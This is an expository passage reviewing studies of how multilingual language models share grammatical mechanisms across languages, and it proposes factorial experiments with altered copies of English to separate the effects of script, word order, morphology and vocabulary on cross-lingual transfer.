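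In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) looked for units that respond to grammatical rules. Like Issam and colleagues with their bilingual models, they selected the units that responded most differently to acceptable and unacceptable sentences. They took the top 1% of units for each of 67 English grammatical phenomena. Switching these units off lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 points across seven models, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop ranged from 0.8 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.9 in Gemma 3.

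In Gemma 3, the units for agreement, as in *the cats sleep*, overlapped by 10.0% between English and Russian and by 2.2% between English and Chinese. Two random sets of this size would overlap by 1%. Part of the difference may come from the tests, since Russian verbs agree with their subjects as English verbs do, whereas the Chinese test covered pronouns and classifiers, which are words placed between a number and a noun.

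Even the Russian overlap may not be purely grammatical. In a control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in English sentences with another that kept them grammatical. The units that responded to this change overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%.

The study also compared subject–verb agreement across 57 languages and found that languages with more similar syntax shared more units. This result is only a correlation, because the study did not switch off units found in one language and test the model in another.

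*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) studies combinations of units, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few "features" from a large set. One feature might be active on plural nouns.

They applied this to Llama 3 and Aya 23, each with 8 billion parameters, in 23 languages. For each language and grammatical concept, they trained a simple classifier on the model's vectors and listed the 32 features that influenced it most. Up to half of these features were shared across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. When they removed the features shared by at least two languages, the accuracy of the Llama 3 classifiers fell to 61%, close to guessing.

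Brinkmann and colleagues then changed single features while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often turned a present-tense translation into a past-tense one, or a singular into a plural, and rarely affected other grammatical properties. But the researchers had to set the features to unusually high values, and the output sometimes broke down. Some features that strongly influenced a classifier had little effect on the model's output. The autoencoders were trained mostly on English text, so they may have missed features specific to other languages, which would make shared features look more common than they are.

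### One intervention, step by step

Activation patching is a common intervention in which researchers record a vector while the model reads one prompt and insert it while the model reads another. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) describes a test of word meanings that uses this method, with prompts that ask for translations of words such as *mill*.

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, tested grammar with a more selective version. They avoided sparse autoencoders partly because these find interpretable features even in untrained networks. Their test works as follows for English and Italian:

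1. The model reads *The man near the cabinet*, which should continue with *is*. The researchers record its vector b for *The man* after a chosen layer.
2. The model reads *The men near the cabinet*, which should continue with *are*. They record the vector s for *The men*.
3. They search for a direction a, a vector of length 1, that separates singular from plural. They replace b with b + (s · a − b · a) × a and adjust a until the model continues the singular sentence with *are*. If b · a is −2 and s · a is 3, they add 5a to b and leave the rest of b unchanged.
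4. They keep a fixed and turn to Italian. They record the vectors for *L'uomo* and *Gli uomini* in *L'uomo vicino alla tavola* ("the man near the table") and its plural, and apply the same formula to them.
5. They measure how much probability moves from *è* ("is") to *sono* ("are").

Only the direction *a* carries over from English, so the Italian sentence receives no vector from an English one. If the Italian verb changes, the model must represent number along a similar direction in both languages and use it to choose the verb. Boguraev and colleagues call this transfer, but it measures sharing in a finished model, not an improvement in Italian from training in English.

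### Four models and fifteen languages

Boguraev and colleagues repeated the procedure at every layer and at three positions in the sentence, and tested each direction in all the other languages. Two of their models, mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) and Tiny Aya (3.4 billion), were built to be multilingual. The other two were Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The 15 languages were English, German, Dutch, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Galician, Romanian, Russian, Bulgarian, Farsi, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, though not every phenomenon exists in all of them.

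| Phenomenon | English example | Languages | Effect of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | *The man / The men near the cabinet* → *is / are* | 12 | −0.43 to −0.58 |
| Gender of pronouns | *James / Mary lied because* → *he / she* | 13 | −0.32 to −0.50 |
| Gap after a question word | *I know that / what she saw* → *the* / full stop | 7 | −0.54 to −1.04 |

In the last example, *I know that she saw* needs an object, while *I know what she saw* is complete. The distance column gives the change in the intervention's effect per standard deviation of syntactic distance in lang2vec, over the three positions. All nine values are negative and statistically significant, so directions carried over better between languages with more similar syntax.

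Directions learned in one language worked significantly better in other languages than in two controls, for every phenomenon, model and position. One control replaced the correct continuations with unrelated words, such as *dog* and *give*. The other tested each direction on a different phenomenon.

The results for agreement also held with new verbs, such as *has* and *have*, so the directions were not tied to particular words. The evidence for gaps is weaker, because with new continuations, in most cases the effect was no longer significantly larger than with unrelated words.

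Language family had a less consistent effect than distance. Directions for subject–verb agreement worked significantly better within a family than across all languages at one position in all four models, but directions for gaps never did. Larger models did not share significantly more or less than smaller ones.

These results do not show that syntax itself is responsible, because syntactic distance was correlated with token overlap, the share of related words and the features in Grambank, and the study had too few languages to separate their effects. But directions carried over between languages in different scripts, so shared tokens cannot be the whole explanation.

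### Hubs

Boguraev and colleagues then asked whether the amount of training text determines which languages share most. They used only mGPT because the sources of its training text are public. For each language, they measured how well its directions worked in other languages and how well directions from other languages worked in it. They expected directions to transfer well out of languages with plenty of text and into languages with little.

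Languages that were strong in one role tended to be strong in the other (correlations of 0.70 for agreement, 0.89 for pronouns and 0.44 for gaps). The paper calls these languages hubs and compares their scores with two possible causes. One is typological centrality, a language's average syntactic similarity to the others in the study.

| Correlation of the hub score with | Agreement | Pronouns | Gaps |
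|---|---|---|---|
| Typological centrality | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Number of documents | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

Boguraev and colleagues conclude that hubs are the typologically central languages rather than those with the most text, but they call this suggestive because each correlation rests on 7 to 13 languages. The two correlations are close for pronouns. The correlations for gaps cover seven languages, and with that few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant, so even the higher one is borderline.

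The document counts also only approximate mGPT's training data. They come from mC4, a public web collection that supplied much of the text, and they exclude Wikipedia and do not reflect the developers' filtering. Most of the languages have plentiful text, and this narrow range makes any effect of quantity harder to detect. The study therefore cannot show how much a language with little text, such as Yoruba, would share.

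The link with centrality adds little to the earlier finding about distance. Suppose that the effect of language i on language j falls steadily with the distance d between them:

effect(i → j) = c − k × d(i, j)

The average effect of i on all the others is then c − k × (average distance from i to the others). The languages closest to the rest will therefore be hubs, and which languages these are depends on the sample. All 12 languages in the agreement test are Indo-European, and six of them are Romance. With more languages like Japanese, Turkish and Hindi, the centre of the sample would move.

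### Sharing and scores

Languages sharing mechanisms inside a model is different from their benefiting from each other's training text. In Boguraev and colleagues' study, good sources were also good recipients. In the ATLAS matrix, which concerns the effect of training text, English was a good source but a weaker recipient. Differences in the amount or quality of text could produce such an asymmetry between two languages even if the model used the same mechanisms for both.

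A stronger test is to align languages more closely inside a model and see whether transfer improves. Deshpande and colleagues found that models with better-matched embeddings transferred better, but they did not change the matching by itself. In *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) trained XLM-R to give translations similar vectors, using German–English, English–Kazakh, Japanese–Kazakh or Kazakh–Korean text. They then fine-tuned it in English and tested it in nine other languages.

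The effect of bringing translated sentences closer together depended on how the model was fine-tuned. On topic classification, training only the final layer gave an accuracy of 0.72, and bringing translations closer together raised it by 0.10 to 0.15. Fine-tuning the whole model gave 0.88 without this step, and adding it changed accuracy by at most 0.01. For part-of-speech tagging with only the final layer trained, the largest gains came from extra training on filling gaps in text, with no objective that linked the languages.

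Veitsman and colleagues suggest that training a model for tagging and training it to align languages pull the parameters in different directions, since the gradients for the two were often unrelated or opposed. They tested only one model, and another study found the opposite. *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) reports that aligning the middle layers raised scores in every group of languages tested. Languages with little text gained the most, 3.8 points of F1. Languages with plenty of text gained less, probably because the model already represented them much as it did English.

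## Experiments that would separate the factors

Deshpande and colleagues changed a language's script and word order separately and together, but no published experiment seems to have tested every combination of these changes with changes to morphology and shared vocabulary. A factorial experiment would let researchers measure the effect of each change with and without the others, which no set of real languages allows.

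### Sixteen copies of English

English is a convenient base because it has the best parsers. A program would parse each sentence and apply any combination of four changes. In the table, letters shifted one place along the alphabet stand for characters that English does not use.

| Factor | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | the dog chased the black cat |
| Script | Replace every letter with an unused character | uif eph dibtfe uif cmbdl dbu |
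| Word order | Put objects before verbs, and use postpositions | the dog the black cat chased |
| Morphology | Add invented endings for subjects and objects | the dogel chased the black catun |
| Shared vocabulary | Replace word stems with invented ones in Latin letters | ka mip torved ka dulk sen |
| All four | Apply every change | lb njqfm lb evml tfovo upswfe |

Four factors with two settings each give 2⁴ = 16 copies of English, one of them unchanged. Each model would learn English and one copy, either mixed from the start or with English first. With three random seeds for each combination, that makes 16 × 2 × 3 = 96 runs.

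All 16 copies should come from the same documents, and the English text should come from different documents of the same kind, because exact translations make transfer look easier than it is. The program should reorder whole words before tokenization, since moving tokens also damages morphology. Some tests cannot be used on the altered text. Deshpande and colleagues left question answering out of their experiments with random and realistic reordering because the words of an answer could end up scattered across the sentence. They did test it with reversal, which keeps those words together.

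The monolingual controls would roughly double the computing needed. *Bilingual Language Models Capture Cross-Linguistic Influence in Second-Language Reading* (2026) trained a separate English-only model for each of its 11 language pairs, so that each control had the same tokenizer as its bilingual model. Here, English-only and copy-only controls for 16 tokenizers and three seeds would add as many as 96 runs, for a total of 192. *Alignment without Transfer* (von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu, 2026) used about 7,300 hours of computing on AI chips to train 39 models with a billion parameters each. At that rate, 192 runs would take about 36,000 hours. Much smaller models would be enough for a first pass. Mayer Martins and colleagues trained about 2,000 of them for their study of word order.

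This design doesn't fully separate script from shared vocabulary. A copy of English in new characters shares no tokens with English even if its words are the same, so inventing new words can make little further difference. An experiment could instead keep the spelling and give each language its own token for every word. *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026) describes earlier work with manipulations like this, which found that sharing any tokens was better than sharing none, even for words that look alike but differ in meaning.

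### Main effects and an interaction

Suppose a model learns English and then trains on a copy, and its loss on English rises by the amounts below. The numbers are invented, and each is an average over the four copies that share a script and word order but differ in morphology and vocabulary.

| | English word order | New word order |
|---|---|---|
| English script | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| New script | 0.30 | 0.90 |

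The main effect of a factor is the average change in the result when that factor changes:

main effect of script = [(0.30 − 0.10) + (0.90 − 0.20)] / 2 = 0.45

main effect of word order = [(0.20 − 0.10) + (0.90 − 0.30)] / 2 = 0.35

The interaction shows how much the effect of one factor depends on the other:

interaction = (0.90 − 0.30) − (0.20 − 0.10) = 0.50

A researcher who changed one factor at a time would find that a new script adds 0.20 and a new word order adds 0.10. Adding both to the starting value of 0.10 predicts a rise of 0.40 when both change, but the actual rise is 0.90, and the difference of 0.50 is the interaction. The main effect of script, 0.45, is the average of two different effects, since a new script adds 0.20 with the English order and 0.70 with the new one.

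Three seeds are few, but a factorial design uses every run in every comparison. Within one training regime, a main effect compares 24 runs with 24 others, and an interaction compares four groups of 12. If σ is the standard deviation between seeds, the standard error is 0.29σ for a main effect and 0.58σ for an interaction, compared with 0.82σ for a comparison of just two copies with three seeds each. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, which also used three seeds, lists low statistical power as one possible reason that an effect in its synthetic tests did not appear in natural sentences.

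### Why eight copies are not enough

A common way to save computing is to run half of the combinations, here 48 runs instead of 96. The standard choice is the eight copies with an even number of changes (none, two or four). In these copies, script and word order match, meaning both are changed or both are unchanged, exactly when morphology and vocabulary match. The estimate of the script–order interaction is therefore the sum of the script–order and morphology–vocabulary interactions. If these were 0.50 and −0.50, the estimate would be zero.

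The design also merges the script–morphology interaction with order–vocabulary, and script–vocabulary with order–morphology. This is acceptable when interactions are small, but in the tagging results of Deshpande and colleagues for English, new characters and reversal did little harm separately and a great deal together. A different set of eight copies could keep the script–order interaction separate, but it would merge a main effect, such as script's, with another interaction. A team limited to 48 runs would learn more by leaving out one factor and testing every combination of the other three.

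### Removing the tokenizer

Changing the script, morphology or vocabulary of a text also changes its tokens. Repeating the 16 copies with byte-level models would remove the tokenizer, but characters in a new script may take more bytes and so make the text longer. Writing English in lowercase and the copy in capitals would avoid this. For a byte-level model trained from scratch, *dog* and *DOG* are equally long but share no bytes. A second version with three-byte characters would then measure the effect of length.

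Von Rad and colleagues tested whether a language's share of the tokenizer's vocabulary affects transfer. They trained models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, alone or paired with English. They varied each language's share by using four 64,000-token tokenizers, trained on 419, 20, five or two languages. They measured transfer as the relative fall in loss per byte after training on the same number of target-language tokens. Adding English helped French most, made little difference to German, and harmed Arabic and Chinese under all four tokenizers. Averaged over the four pairs, the choice of tokenizer shifted transfer by less than half a percentage point.

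Von Rad and colleagues conclude that the script barrier is not an artefact of the tokenizer. Their results make poor coverage of a script an unlikely explanation, but English shares few tokens with Arabic or Chinese however a tokenizer divides its vocabulary, so low token overlap could still contribute to the barrier. The study had only two language pairs with different scripts and one seed per configuration, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate script from other properties of the languages. Experiments with byte-level copies of a language could do this.

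### Matched text and training order

Altered copies make it easy to match the amount of text, because every copy contains the same sentences. They also avoid one objection Poelman and colleagues raise to comparing perplexity across languages, that the test texts differ. Each sentence in a copy has the same meaning as its original, so a researcher can compare the total number of bits a model needs for the copy and for the original.

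Experiments should vary morphology by degree, not just turn it on or off. Poelman and colleagues recommend graded measures instead of labels such as "agglutinative", and a follow-up could give nouns zero, one, two or three separate endings. They also warn that a tokenizer trained on too little text for its vocabulary size stores strings specific to that text. Experiments should therefore keep vocabulary size and the amount of tokenizer training text fixed.

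English always comes first in the 48 sequential runs, so another 48 should start with the copy to control for training order. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* kept English as the second language throughout and recommends varying the second language to separate the effect of position from the effect of similarity between a particular pair of languages. The learning-rate schedule should be the same in all runs, because when Issam and colleagues switched to a linear schedule, positive transfer fell noticeably while negative transfer stayed about the same.

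With more than two languages, the position of each one in the sequence can matter too, as the 52-language experiment of Khelli and colleagues suggested. Four orders are enough to balance four languages:

| Order | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | English | German | Japanese | Hindi |
| B | German | Hindi | English | Japanese |
| C | Hindi | Japanese | German | English |
| D | Japanese | English | Hindi | German |

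Each language appears once in every position and directly follows each of the others once. This would show whether an effect of German occurs only after Japanese.

### Three measurements of forgetting

Researchers need three measurements of forgetting to distinguish suppression from erasure in the sequential runs. They should take them at steps such as 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 of the second stage and at wider intervals after that. Output can be measured by the loss on English and by how often the model writes English when it generates text freely. For the internal representations, researchers can reuse the shuffled-sentence test of Luo and colleagues. Relearning speed gives a third measure, which psychologists call savings in studies of human memory:

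savings = 1 − (steps needed to relearn English) / (steps needed by a model that never learned it)

If the model relearns English in 200 steps and a model trained only on the copy needs 1,000 to learn it, savings are 0.8. If a new script raised the loss on English much more than a new word order did but left the same savings, the script would have suppressed English more without erasing more of it.

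Training settings can also cause erasure. Luo and colleagues found that weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, can destroy old representations after about 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ the decay strength. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, that is 100,000 steps. Runs with the same copy but different settings would therefore show different amounts of forgetting.

Measuring a model's internal representations cannot replace measuring transfer directly. When von Rad and colleagues gave the second language a larger share of the tokenizer's vocabulary, the representations of sentences and their translations became much more similar in the early and middle layers, but transfer did not improve.

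### Real languages in two scripts

Serbian allows a clean natural test of script, because its readers use both the Cyrillic and Latin alphabets and a program can convert one to the other almost perfectly. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, used sparse autoencoders to compare 30 Serbian sentences in both alphabets in Gemma 3 models. The overlap between the features active for the two versions of a sentence rose from 0.50 in the smallest model (270 million parameters) to 0.65 in the largest (27 billion), where 1 means identical sets. For unrelated sentences, the overlap fell from about 0.42 to 0.21. Larger models seem to represent the same sentence more similarly in both scripts, but Karne did not test whether the shared features affect the output.

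Existing models are unsuitable for measuring transfer between Serbian's Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, because they may cover one better than the other. *Synthetic Dataset Creation and Fine-Tuning of Transformer Models for Question Answering* (2024) reports that a Serbian model fine-tuned in each alphabet had a 17.3% higher F1 in Latin. The paper suggests that the model's 32,000-token vocabulary was too small to cover Cyrillic well.

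A better test would pretrain new models on Serbian, written in either Cyrillic or Latin letters, together with either Russian, which uses Cyrillic, or Czech, which uses Latin letters. This gives four kinds of model, each trained on the same amount of text. If a shared script helps, Serbian in Cyrillic should gain more from Russian, and Serbian in Latin letters more from Czech. The interaction formula from the invented example measures this and cancels out any general advantage of one partner or alphabet, which comparing Russian with Czech alone would not do.

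Hindi and Urdu are a less clean pair because their formal vocabularies differ and their scripts don't map exactly onto each other, but these differences make them useful for testing script and vocabulary together. Zhang and colleagues kept the natural imbalance between the two languages when they sampled text, but a new experiment should use equal numbers of words from each. It could test everyday and formal sentences separately, both in native script and romanized. If differences in vocabulary are the main obstacle, romanization should help much more with everyday sentences than with formal ones.

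### Statistics for language pairs

Large comparisons of real languages are still needed, because copies of one language cannot represent the world's grammars. Such comparisons require care with statistics. The ATLAS matrix contains 1,444 scores, but each of its 38 languages is the source in 38 of them and the target in another 38, so the scores are far from independent. For a property of the source language, such as its word order, the error can be estimated with a standard formula:

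design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

Here n is the number of scores for each source, and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between sources. With n = 38 and ρ = 0.29, the share that Dymkiewicz and colleagues found in their fine-tuning experiments, the design effect is 11.7. The 1,444 scores then carry about as much information as 123 independent ones. The true standard error is √11.7, or 3.4, times the naive one, so a result that appears to be 3.4 standard errors from zero is one standard error from zero.

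The remedy is to include the source and target terms described earlier and to split the pair-specific term, p_AB, into effects of script and grammar:

p_AB = β₁ × (same script) + β₂ × (grammatical distance) + remainder

A researcher can estimate the uncertainty in β₁ and β₂ by drawing 38 languages at random with replacement, keeping the scores between the languages drawn, refitting the model, and repeating this thousands of times. Harmsen and colleagues resampled whole source languages this way and got an interval of 0.51 to 0.82 around their correlation of 0.705. The interval is probably too narrow because they did not also resample the target languages. Resampling also cannot correct the estimated scores in ATLAS, so a new matrix should measure more than 80 of the pairs directly.

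The choice of languages matters as much as the formula. Arzt and colleagues found that 71% of the SOV languages in their evaluation set used a non-alphabetic script, compared with 19% of the SVO languages. Among the languages with alphabets, the gap between the two groups still grew with the amount of training text, but only seven of these languages were SOV.

*On the Interplay between Positional Encodings, Morphological Complexity, and Word Order Flexibility* (2025) describes a more deliberate way to select languages. It starts with languages that have enough text in FineWeb2, suitable tests, a Grambank entry and a measure of word order flexibility, then uses 11 Grambank features related to word order. The same method could find languages that break the usual combinations of word order features. Persian, for example, puts the verb last but has prepositions, while Finnish is SVO but mostly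 has postpositions.

### What to repeat at larger scale

The interaction between script and word order most needs checking in larger models, because the evidence for it comes from masked models with eight layers. Training only the four combinations of script and word order at 100 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, with three seeds for each, would take 36 joint runs. The interaction may shrink, since in ATLAS the language pairs that interfered with each other improved most as models grew.

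Experiments on word-order preferences need to test several amounts of training text, because a single amount could give the wrong ranking. In the artificial languages of Arzt and colleagues, SOV was the easiest basic order with 5 MB of text. With 10 MB, the three orders that put the verb before the subject were easiest and SVO was hardest.

Output may not always disappear before representations do. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned code-writing models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on one formatting style, and found this difference in speed only in some cases.

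### Are altered languages too artificial?

Arzt and colleagues found that the same kind of model preferred different word orders in artificial and real languages, which is a good reason to doubt experiments on artificial languages. Verbs were harder to predict than subjects and objects in the artificial languages, but easier in the real ones. The artificial languages were made of invented words without meaning, so a subject gave no hint of which verb might follow. Copies of real text keep such connections between words, so they should be less affected.

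The copies are artificial in other ways too. For example, their words match the original's one to one, though the program could loosen this match by splitting some English words in two and merging others. Even then, a copy can show that changing word order is enough to cause harm, but not how much of the difference between English and Japanese comes from word order.

The results from the copies therefore need testing against real languages. English and German would suit a direct test because they share many tokens but often put the verb in different places. Researchers could train models on English, in its own order or with German-style verb positions, together with German, in its own letters or in new characters. If the interaction found in the copies also holds for real languages, matching the word order should help more when the two languages share no tokens. Researchers could also use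 the effects measured in the 16 copies to predict transfer between real languages left out of the experiment, and compare these predictions with those from source and target averages alone. If the copies do not improve the predictions, the four factors, as the program altered them, do not distinguish good pairs of languages from bad ones.
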